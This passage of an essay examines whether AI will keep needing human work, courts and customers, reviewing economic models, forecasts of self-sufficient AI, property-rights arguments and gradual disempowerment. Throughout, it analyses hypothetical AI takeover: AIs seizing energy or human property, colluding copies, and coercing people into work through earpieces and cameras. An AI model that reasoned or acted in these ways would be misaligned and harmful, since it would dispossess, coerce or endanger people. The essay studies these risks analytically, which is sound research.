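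American politics restrained the United States more than the court did. Congress cut off military aid to the Contras in 1984, restored it in 1986 and let it end in 1988, after close votes. Officials secretly got around the 1984 ban, and some of them faced prosecution for their part in the affair.

This case is compatible with Ikenberry's theory, because the United States stayed in the alliances that he considers most important. But its allies, unlike Nicaragua, were rich countries whose help it wanted. An AI might limit itself for Ikenberry's reasons if it expected rivals to catch up, but it would have less to gain if it expected its lead to keep growing. It might also limit itself only towards other AIs. Concern for its reputation would still protect people if those AIs took its treatment of humans as a sign of how it would later treat other AIs. America's allies do not seem to have drawn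 a similar lesson from its treatment of Nicaragua, since none left its alliances over the judgment.

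## Will AI go on needing human work?

Trade gives AI a reason to leave people alone only if people have something to sell. They own land, chips and power plants, and an AI might buy some of these because it could put them to better use. But Salib and Goldstein point out that this kind of trade ends once every resource belongs to whoever values it most. After that, people would have only their work to offer.

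Salib and Goldstein think people may stay better than AI at some tasks for a long time, because data for training AI on certain jobs is scarce and robots may lack the touch of a human hand. But they expect AI to eventually do everything it finds useful more efficiently than any person. They argue that trade could continue even then.

### The lawyer and the accountant

Someone has an *absolute advantage* in a task if they can do it with fewer resources than others can. They have a *comparative advantage* if they give up less than others by doing it, meaning their opportunity cost is lower. A person who is worse at a task can still have a comparative advantage in it.

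Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who bills clients $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500 in fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

Alice hires help because she is short of time. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to be short of chips or energy. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers and that is better than people at everything this requires, including maintaining its servers. Any computing power it uses to steer a repair robot is unavailable for finding primes. It might therefore offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for maintaining the servers.

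They give two conditions for such trade to last. The AI must be short of some resource that human workers do not use up, and it must lose a lot by diverting a little of that resource to another task. Neither condition limits how intelligent the AI can be. A more capable AI may even gain more from trade, because it gets more out of each chip and so loses more by using chips for work that humans could do.

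### Short of chips or short of energy

People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Suppose an AI needs one hour of chip time and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity to do a repair. A human worker doing the same repair would need no chip time but would use 20 kilowatt-hours of energy, counting food, heating and transport.

| | Value of a chip-hour | Value of a kilowatt-hour | Cost if the AI does the repair | Energy cost of a human worker |
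|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI short of chips | $100 | $1 | $101 | $20 |
| AI short of energy | $1 | $100 | $101 | $2,000 |

The AI that is short of chips can cover the worker's energy, pay up to $81 more and still gain from the hire. The AI that is short of energy would lose by hiring anyone, and it would have a reason to take the worker's energy, which is worth $2,000 to it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

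They suggest that a very capable AI could escape this situation by building fusion reactors, which would make chips scarce again. But it could equally build chip factories until energy was scarce again. Greater ability does not determine which resource runs short, and an AI that depended on people because it lacked chips would have a strong reason to make more chips.

### Good wages or starvation wages

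The economist Noah Smith made the best-known optimistic case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people. In his example, an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in an hour's appointment and a human doctor only $200. But the same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use it there and leave the patients to the human doctor.

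Many technologists told Smith that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a society with abundant AI would also be very rich, and that its people might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Because such a society would keep finding valuable uses for AI, he argued, using it for lesser tasks would always mean giving up more valuable ones.

Smith also saw a danger that AI would compete with people for energy. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but their numbers collapsed because their owners had better uses for city land and for the time spent caring for them. When he republished the essay in his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026, he stressed that good jobs were possible but not guaranteed. He now reads it as a case for laws that stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need. He assumes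 in the essay that people own AI, but he lists AI gaining ownership of its own means of production among his worries. The good outcome he describes may therefore need a government that can still make AI's owners obey such laws.

Comparative advantage shows that some trade can benefit both sides, but the weaker side may still earn too little to eat, as Barnett argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task. AGI would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers. If factories, railways and other equipment did not increase as quickly, each extra worker would add less to output and wages would fall.

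Even if equipment grew as fast as labour, the supply of land would not. In the standard formula Barnett uses, output is A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where A is technology, L is labour, K is equipment, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. If c is 0.1, multiplying both labour and equipment by 1,000 cuts wages to a half, and multiplying both by a million cuts them to a quarter. Better technology could make up for this. Doubling A, for example, would cancel the thousandfold case's loss. Barnett thinks innovation might keep wages up for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits.

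In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and labour would become scarce. AI workers remove that floor because they can keep working at any wage that covers their running costs. Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about wages alone, and he notes that people could still live well on dividends, government benefits or charity. But those incomes depend on AI, or its owners, continuing to respect shareholders' rights, pay taxes or give to charity.

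### What a worker would be worth

The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out a fuller model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can do any task given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy needs more of it to keep growing, as it does with energy production. All other work is *supplementary*, which might include hospitality and live performance.

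In the long run, AI does every bottleneck task in this model, even though comparative advantage suggests that people and AI should specialize. If people alone did one bottleneck task, it would hold the economy back as AI produced more and more of everything else, so it would be worthwhile to use some compute there too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may go on making both goods, and its own costs then set their relative price.

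If all work is bottleneck work, total output settles at A × (Q + H), where Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replace every human worker, and A is the output per unit of compute. Workers earn the value of the compute they save. If replacing a nurse took 5 units of compute and each unit produced $10,000 a year, the nurse would earn $50,000 a year.

Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). It is half when there is as much compute as it would take to replace everyone, 1% when there is 99 times as much, and approaches zero as compute grows further. In a second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research, the formula implies that pay rises as technology improves. This is closer to Smith's picture, but labour's share still shrinks towards zero.

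Salib and Goldstein mention, however, that human work could take a larger share of the economy if AI made most other things cheap. Similarly, as farming and manufacturing became more efficient in the twentieth century, their share of the economy shrank and the share of slower, more labour-intensive work grew. In Restrepo's model, this could last only until AI could also do the remaining bottleneck work.

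Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they would earn their old wages, so the wider economy must be paying workers at least that much on average. The argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI for it. Restrepo replies that people's combined income from wages and land would still rise, since people own the land. This assumes that whoever controls the AI leaves the zone alone and respects people's titles to the land.

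Some workers could lose badly even if the total rose. If compute is plentiful and only the quality of software limits automation, a worker's pay drops suddenly when AI can do the last task that needed their skills.

### Why AI might gain little from trade

Under Restrepo's formula, trade with AI helps people but gives AI no reason to keep them alive. The owners of compute earn A × Q, the same as they would earn if there were no people. The nurse saves them $50,000 worth of compute and costs them $50,000 in wages.

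If a nurse's work saves an AI $50,000 a year and the AI pays the nurse $20,000, the AI gains $30,000. Higher wages weaken its reason for restraint, because each extra dollar paid to the worker reduces that gain by a dollar. Wages can be high and the reason for restraint strong only while human work saves AI enough for both sides to gain a lot.

Fortune (2026) emphasized a more comforting part of Restrepo's argument, that much human work may never be important enough to automate. But people whose work is not worth automating cannot achieve much by refusing to do it. Restrepo writes that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that with AGI "we would not be missed".

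The argument from comparative advantage also compares trade only with not trading, but a strong party could instead take what it wants. Suppose human work adds 1% to an AI's output, while the land and energy that people own would add 3%. An AI that could seize the land and energy with little effort would gain by doing so, even if all its contracts with people had benefited both sides. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, connect Restrepo's model to the idea that AGI might find useful things to trade for with people, as people might with ants. But people who build a house take the ground from ants without trading for it.

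### What AI still needs people to do

In these models, machines can do all useful work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI clearly lacked the abilities it would need to survive without people, though AI companies were already trying to automate as much of their own research as they could.

In another Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra defines AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. This measures how much progress depends on people more directly than counting how often they take part in that research, since some of their contributions may be small. Cotra warns that when a milestone seems only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the forecast.

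An AI that passed this test would still run on hardware that people build and maintain. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra describes what it would take to end this dependence. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. At first it would need robots to keep the power on and repair the buildings, the chips and one another. It could make some extra copies by writing more efficient software, but to keep growing it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Planned Obsolescence adds that over longer periods it would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, cope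 with its own pollution and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

If people were still building and maintaining the power plants when they died, even a very capable AI might not get robots into place to do that work before the grid failed. Cotra expects a confusing period in which AIs and robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the last few human workers are.

### Two forecasts

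In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has reported on self-driving cars and delivery robots. Their answers differ by decades.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will be self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 |
| What holds robots back | More their control software than their bodies | Hands, durability and the cost of repairs |
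| Unwritten knowledge in chip factories | AI could learn it through training or trial and error | Could take decades to recover if the experts vanished |
| People AI would need just before then | Possibly only thousands | Probably tens of millions |

Lee gives a 10 to 20% chance that self-sufficient AI will never exist. He says humanoid robots can dance but struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it, because that requires a fine sense of touch. He adds that a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Cotra answers that people already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps 10,000, and that better AI might make even today's robot bodies useful.

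The number of working robots depends as much on how long they last as on how many are made. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would build about 10 million in ten years. If the robots lasted ten years, nearly all of those would still be working. If each broke down for good after a week, only about 100,000 would be working at any time in the tenth year, even though factories were making 5 million a year.

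Growth could be faster if robots made the robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. But the loop needs people until robots can do every step, including repairs. Cotra also thinks AI might bypass humanoid robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This is much more speculative, though she is reluctant to call it very unlikely.

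Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the discussion, he thought one company's robots were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human labour and low profits slowed them down. Low profits are less of an obstacle in chip production, where demand is so high that companies have much more to gain from automation. The delivery robots are therefore weak evidence about automation in the factories that matter most to AI, though they may be better evidence about the mines and repair crews on which those factories depend.

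### Some people or most people

AI could still need some people long after it stopped needing most of them. Lee's estimate is tens of millions. If the number were 50 million, that would be about 0.6% of the world's population, and AI would not need the work of everyone else.

The few people whose work AI still needed could protect everyone else by refusing to work unless AI treated everyone well. Lee thinks these workers would be spread all over the world, because a mine in Chile needs someone at that mine. A strike in one essential place could therefore do a lot of damage. But being spread out would make it harder for the workers to organize, and an AI with a large stock of spare parts could wait for them to give up. It could also offer them a comfortable life in return for ignoring what happened to everyone else.

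Their bargaining power would depend on how easily AI could replace them. If billions of people could do the 50 million jobs, anyone who refused could expect to be replaced. An engineer who knows why a particular machine in a chip factory keeps failing is much harder to replace. Such people might have real power over AI, but only until someone recorded what they knew or an AI worked it out.

### Work without consent

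AI could also stop needing people's consent before it stopped needing their work. Lee expects that a decade or more before robots can affordably do everything people do, an AI could run a society with "willing human bodies". The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do. He hopes people would not put up with this. Cotra notes that AI might manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs to become self-sufficient. She also thinks it could control the world while still depending on people for physical work.

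Slaveholders could profit from forced labour even when free workers would have produced more. But unfree workers have little reason to come up with new ideas, as Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* points out, so an AI that needed human creativity would lose something by using force. It would lose much less if it only needed people to follow instructions, such as where to move boxes. An AI could use unskilled people in place of experts by instructing them through an earpiece and watching them through a camera. This would also make it easier to force them to work, because they would have no special knowledge to hold back and would find it harder to work slowly unnoticed.

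Workers with skills that AI lacked would be safer, since they could do a lot of harm by doing their jobs badly. Salib and Goldstein suggest a law forbidding AIs to get better at valuable tasks in which people still have an absolute advantage, so that AIs would keep a reason to cooperate. But companies have strong reasons to make AIs better at those tasks. Cotra expects AI developers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper.

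## Will AI go on needing human courts?

AI could need law long after it stopped needing human workers. AIs that owned property, lent to one another and signed contracts would want a way to settle disputes without fighting. They would probably not want human judges, who would be very slow by their standards. But people could still be safe if the rules AIs enforced among themselves also protected human lives and property. The hopeful argument is that AIs could not easily stop applying those rules to people while keeping them for one another.

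### A country to retire in

When Robin Hanson asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill and had no values of their own. Hanson thought this was a mistake. He compared the choice to that of someone who has to move to another country. That person would want a place where their skills were in demand, goods were cheap and theft was rare. They would not look for a nation of sickly and stupid people, or study surveys of what its citizens value.

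Hanson thinks sharing a world with robots is like choosing a country to work in while they are about as capable as people, and will be more like choosing one to retire in once they are far more capable. Retired people have few skills to sell and depend on the locals to respect their property. If robots use the same law with people as with one another, he expects human savings to buy a comfortable but not central place in a very rich world.

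People who retire abroad have other protections too. They can move again if the country turns against them, their home governments may complain on their behalf, and local businesses want their money. Hanson's argument relies on the shared law instead. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes enforcing contracts for retirement and inheritance so consistently that our descendants, including machines, would fear that breaking them might unravel contract law in general. He also recommends making the difference between humans and robots less noticeable.

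### How a coalition could protect the weak

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, at first thought that law would protect people only while AI was about as weak as they were. She partly changed her mind after working out how law keeps its power:

1. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. The fighting is wasteful, but whoever is on top profits from it.
2. Law creates a very large group whose members commit in advance to side with whoever is attacked, so a strong attacker faces an even stronger coalition.
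3. Anyone who wants to break this commitment must persuade a majority, measured by power, to break it at the same time. Everyone they approach has a reason to report them, because the coalition may punish even those who keep quiet about a plot.
4. If a majority does manage to rob a minority, its members have shown that robbery can work. Each of them should then expect more attempts, and might be in the next minority.

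In this account, restraint can hold even if the victims are powerless, as long as no single agent is stronger than all the others combined and enough of the powerful keep their commitment.

Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AIs, and each AI that hears of a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it. A plotter needs 50 allies for a majority, and the chance that none of them reports the plot is about 8%. With three AIs, the plotter needs one ally, and the chance that the ally doesn't report the plot is 95%.

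Grace thinks neither the difficulty of plotting nor the fear of being the next target is specific to humans. She allows that compassion also puts people off such plots, so AIs without it might find them somewhat easier to organize.

However, the fear of being next gives an AI a reason to stay out of a robbery only if its refusal might stop the robbery. If the robbery is going ahead anyway, an AI that stays out gets no share of the loot and is just as likely to be the next victim. In that case, the coalition has to punish those who join in.

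### Property as a focal point

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, develops the idea further. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that many agents keep to because each expects the others to do so. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he does not assume that AIs will want to buy human work. He thinks property rights could protect even people who lived entirely off their investments.

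Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because taking everything from one state would destroy trust in property everywhere. The gain would also be small, at about $3,000 for each American outside Alaska.

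In a podcast interview, Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi cites the Bolsheviks as evidence of what happens when trust in property collapses. They seized Russia's industry and requisitioned its peasants' crops after 1917, and he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks were taking things from people who produced them. Robbing people who produced nothing would stop work only if it made the AIs that did work expect to lose their own property.

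Assadi expects that many AIs would go on needing human courts. He imagines an economy with weak, medium and strong AIs, in which humans are weaker still. The weak AIs earn wages for now, but they know that better models will one day make them obsolete. Like humans, they will then have savings but nothing to offer. A rule that lets others rob anyone who is no longer useful therefore threatens them too.

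Even if the strongest AIs never become obsolete, Assadi thinks they might leave humans alone to avoid a "general strike" by weaker AIs. The host, Daniel Filan, supposes that the strongest AIs do 60% of the work. He points out that they could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, whereas the other 49 states could not replace Alaskans with copies of other Americans. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be best for simple jobs. The possibility of a strike gives the strongest AIs a reason to treat weaker AIs well, but it protects humans only if the weaker AIs would strike over the robbery of humans before anyone had threatened the weaker AIs themselves.

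### What law adds to a stag hunt

Salib and Goldstein give law a similar role between humans and AIs. Valuable trade creates a stag hunt, in which each side needs evidence that the other means to cooperate. They argue that giving AIs enforceable rights would be a costly signal that humans understood the gains from peace and meant to pursue them. Some legal scholars think law's main function is to help people know what to expect from one another, and that deterrence matters less.

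Salib and Goldstein also discuss two arguments that law makes little difference. Realists in international relations hold that states obey international law only when they want to, because no world government enforces it. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson argued that neighbours in close-knit communities settle most disputes through informal norms and reputation. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI companies, judges and police live under a government, and that informal norms work best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly. An AI economy would be enormous and often impersonal, so they expect it to need formal law. They may be right, but AIs that could instantly check one another's records might be able to rely on reputation in much larger groups than people can.

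The model of a stag hunt between humans and AIs assumes that humans can still do some damage. If humans could not, the AIs might still be in a stag hunt with one another, but with at least two peaceful outcomes, one in which they defend everyone's property and one in which they defend only that of AIs. Law could help them settle on either.

Assadi points out that property does not come from human instinct. Many hunter-gatherers make successful hunters share their kills, and ridicule, shun or even murder those who refuse. AIs could therefore have property law without human instincts. But these hunter-gatherers also show that a society can enforce its rules strictly without protecting what anyone has accumulated.

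### Drawing the line at humans

Grace warns that her mechanism could fail if the line between humans and AIs were obvious. If everyone expected AIs to side with AIs, a plotter would have much less secret persuading to do, and the coalition might even punish those who defended humans. If no other division was as clear, robbing humans would also look like a special case, so AIs would have less reason to fear being next. She thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, all under the same laws. Laws that treat AIs as a separate class, such as Utah's ban on legal personhood for AI, make the line clearer.

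The dispossession of Native Americans and Māori suggests that such a line can last a long time. American and New Zealand courts went on protecting settlers' land titles, including titles to land taken from its earlier owners. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees harmed even the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers and the later wars were worse. But the removal damaged trust between the United States and Native nations, and settlers did not stop buying and improving land for fear that the government would take theirs next.

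In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to leave humans out of the property rules they keep among themselves, as humans leave out animals. They point out that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his own barn concludes that he is a thief. An AI that saw another AI take human property might likewise see no threat to its own.

Assadi replies that animals are outside the property system because they cannot understand an offer. Grace has argued that people would trade even with ants if they could tell the ants what they wanted, such as having pipes cleaned. People understand contracts, even if AIs make some that are too complicated for them. Assadi's example is Amazon, which does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, though he may understand little of its software or corporate structure. But courts and police that Amazon does not control protect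 the ice cream seller. A closer comparison to AI would be a world where companies like Amazon ran the courts.

Filan argues that if fear of setting a bad example were a strong motive, people who expected AI to become more powerful than them might stop killing animals such as pigs. Assadi says that most people have never thought about this, while AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. Filan's impression is that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians. This is weak evidence, because one person's diet will hardly affect how AIs behave. But one AI among millions could likewise reason that its own conduct will hardly affect how later AIs behave.

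### Inspecting minds and merging

AIs may also have ways to trust one another that people cannot share. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that the other could verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from one made to cheat them. An AI that could verify that the others meant to turn only on humans would have little reason to fear being next. If all the AIs merged or handed power to one successor, no coalition would remain to punish anyone.

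Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate so well. He writes that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. Less capable AIs might also be unable to inspect it properly, leaving them in much the same position as humans. These are good reasons to doubt that AIs will trust one another perfectly, but even imperfect inspection could make robbing humans safer if it made further robberies among AIs unlikely enough.

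He accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes more powerful than everyone else. In the essay, he estimates a 5 to 10% chance that software alone will drive an explosion in AI capability, which could produce such an AI. In the interview, he puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### The city governed by mice

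Yudkowsky and Soares use a thought experiment to challenge the hope that humans could keep most property. They imagine a city that mice legally govern and mostly own, where the mice make decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans in this city will end up with almost all the power. They do not claim to know when or how, only that an arrangement so mismatched to each side's abilities will not last.

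This argument is persuasive against a plan in which people own most of the world and govern it indefinitely, but less so against Hanson's retirement plan. The mice own a great deal and cannot understand or use the law that protects them. People who owned a small part of the city and left others to govern would be a less tempting target, and they could go to court. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if people do not lose their wealth fast enough by other means, AIs will seize it while respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little power.

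AIs might also get what they want without robbing anyone, by changing the law. In a comment on *Chalmers Reply #2*, a reader imagines AIs voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal and feeds fires, and eventually charging anyone who wants it. A high land tax could similarly drive out owners who earned little from their land. Such rules would apply to everyone but mainly hurt humans, so most AIs would have no reason to see them as a threat.

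### Why pensioners keep their savings

Supporters of the hopeful view often compare humans in an AI economy to pensioners. Workers could easily overpower pensioners and take their savings, but they don't. This might suggest that law can protect people who are no longer useful.

Law is only one of several explanations for the safety of the elderly, though. The young care about their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and pensioners vote. Grace notes that this safety is poor evidence for the power of law, because compassion would explain it equally well. Assadi also does not want to rely much on the comparison.

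Germans showed both concern for relatives and fear of being next when the Nazi government secretly killed tens of thousands of disabled people. Some families protested. In August 1941 the Catholic bishop Clemens August von Galen warned in a sermon that if the state could kill unproductive people, nobody would be safe once they grew old or came home from the war disabled. Hitler halted the main gassing programme later that month, but the killing continued by starvation and lethal injection. The bishop's warning was powerful because his listeners expected to grow old and had sons at the front.

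An AI has no parents and does not age, so its closest equivalent to growing old is becoming obsolete. Even obsolescence might not worry an AI that expected upgrades. Assadi suggests that people might be upgraded too, but Filan thinks this would be harder, since developers can design AIs to be easy to upgrade.

A better test of law would be a group that most people would not mind robbing. Grace suggests criminals, some foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. She thinks such groups often fare badly but usually better than they would without law, though she says she has not studied the question closely. Even the dead are an imperfect test, because although courts carry out their wills, heirs have a reason to sue and the living want their own wills respected.

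### A seizure by 100 AIs

Suppose 100 equally powerful AIs each own property worth 1,000, and humans own 2,000 altogether, just under 2% of the total. If the AIs seize the human property at no cost and divide it equally, each gains 20.

If the exclusion then spreads, some AIs will rob others. Robbery by itself only moves property around, so an AI that does not know whether it will rob or be robbed can expect to gain as much as it loses. But it can also expect to lose its share of whatever the fighting destroys and of the investment that stops. If this loss comes to 20% of everything, each AI can expect to lose 204 of the 1,020 it would own after the seizure.

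| Chance that exclusion spreads | Gain from the seizure | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2 | +18 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 10% | 20 | 20 | About 0 |
| 25% | 20 | 51 | −31 |
| 50% | 20 | 102 | −82 |

The seizure is worthwhile if the chance of spreading is below about 10%. If spreading would destroy 80% of everything, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. An AI that cared more about avoiding ruin than about winning would also have a lower threshold. One that had an even chance of losing everything and gave no weight to what it might win would have a threshold of about 4%.

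The size of the human share matters even more. If humans owned 20,000, a sixth of the total, each AI would gain 200, and the seizure would be worthwhile unless the chance of exclusion spreading was above 83%. If humans owned half the total, each AI would gain 1,000 and lose only 400 even if exclusion was certain to spread. So people may be safer with a small share, which could still make them rich if the economy grew enough.

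These figures assume that each AI's choice decides whether the seizure happens. An AI that hears of the plot early also has to consider that the plot might fail. If the coalition would punish it by taking all of its 1,000, joining for a gain of 20 is worthwhile only if it is at least 98% sure the plot will succeed. It could hardly be that sure if AIs usually defended everyone's property, but it might be if humans were the obvious group to exclude and every AI expected the others to join.

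### Rivals, copies and shared property

Having more AIs makes it harder to organize a majority in secret, but it also makes it more likely that at least one will seize human property. Filan worries that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of doing so, and that the first seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. If 100 AIs decided independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that the other AIs might punish the first offender to protect the system.

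The number of AIs matters much less if they are all alike. A hundred copies of one model might reach the same decision without plotting, so there would be no plot for anyone to report. Salib and Goldstein warn that if AIs could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves, contract and property rights might no longer give them a reason to keep the peace. Suppose 60 of the 100 AIs were copies that could rely on one another. After robbing humans, they could rob the other 40 AIs as well, without fearing that they would be next. Each copy would end up with 1,360 instead of 1,020, even if the fighting destroyed 20% of everything.

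Some kinds of mixed ownership could make humans harder to exclude. If humans and AIs own shares in the same company, the AIs can cancel the humans' shares and keep their own, as long as the records show who owns which shares. Debts are harder to separate. If AIs had lent humans 1,500 against the humans' 2,000 of property, the lenders would oppose any seizure that did not repay them. Repaying them would leave only 500, or 5 for each AI, and the seizure would be worthwhile only if the chance of spreading was below about 2.5%. But AIs would keep lending to humans only if they expected humans to repay them.

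## Will AI go on needing human customers, taxpayers and soldiers?

People can lose protection from the powerful without anyone breaking a law. A company that no longer sells to people has little reason to please them, and a government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to consult them. AI could bring about both changes while courts stay open and elections take place on time. Protection would lapse because laws were rewritten or bypassed, and those who stopped depending on the public might themselves be human.

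*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without people. The second reason may matter even more, but it is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, about 60% of national output is paid to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of national output.

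If AI did the work, people would lose the wages they spend, and governments would collect less tax from them. Competition would still push companies and states to replace people with AI, even if no AI sought power, because those that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas that ruin the people who hold them tend to die out with those people. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. AIs could preserve such an idea and keep spreading it to people even if it destroyed every human community that adopted it.

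### How customers discipline a company

Losing only some of its customers can seriously damage a company. Suppose a company earns 100 and spends 90, of which 80 goes on buildings and equipment that cost the same however much it sells. If it loses 15% of its sales, its revenue falls to 85 but its costs fall only to 88.5, turning a profit of 10 into a loss of 3.5.

AI companies have very large bills of this kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had $17 billion in revenue and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

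About $70 billion of this falls due within a year, roughly what Anthropic would earn in that time at the same rate, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Anthropic may not have to spend the full total, because about $214 billion of it carries termination rights or conditions. The company also had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Unhappy customers could therefore hurt Anthropic badly, though probably not quickly.

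Investors can react faster. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* that some investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic, down from the $2 trillion they had expected. 吕 also reports that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. On the day in October when Anthropic told investors that its growth had slowed, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell by 15%, though unexpectedly high US inflation also worried investors that day.

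Customers put strong pressure on AI companies, but mostly over things they notice. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so customers were getting cheaper AI. They could punish a company for a hidden safety problem only if they knew about it and cared enough to leave. Large bills also give a company a reason to release more capable models sooner, which may make it less careful.

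### When AI agents buy from AI agents

An AI agent that shops for a family still passes on the family's wishes if it follows them. It might discipline shops better than the family could, because it could check the records of thousands of suppliers before buying a loaf of bread. But if it looked only at price and quality, a shop wouldn't lose the family's business by treating its staff badly, even if the family would have minded.

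Human wishes matter less if AIs buy for purposes of their own, or for companies that trade mainly with one another. For instance, a mine could sell metal to a robot factory, the factory could sell robots to the mine and to a data centre, and the data centre could sell computing power to both. These companies could grow for a long time without selling anything to a person.

Suppose human spending stays at 70 while all other spending grows from 30 to 930. People can still buy everything they bought before. But for a company whose sales are split in the same proportions, a boycott by half of its human customers would now reduce sales by 3.5% instead of 35%.

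Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a case in which people stay as rich as before but lose influence. In a worse case, which they call "absolute disempowerment", AI buyers outbid people for land and energy, and companies stop making some of the things people need to live.

### Income without wages

People with income from property can be customers without earning wages. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that if AIs do all the work and earn nothing, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among their many copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax them. Human spending could then keep growing even if no human had a job.

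It might be the spending of very few humans, though. Suppose ten people in a village of 100 own all the machines and receive 40 a year, while the other 90 earn 60 by working. Automation then doubles output, and the owners receive all 200. Total human income has doubled, but 90 villagers have none. Davidson accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated, and denies only that all humans would lose it.

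A government could tax the owners and support everyone else, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who once funded the state would then depend on it. Davidson suggests giving everyone capital, requiring them to keep it invested and letting them spend only the returns. The state would then not have to decide each year to support people, but it would still have to be willing to protect their shares. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, but that would not be possible in an economy without human work.

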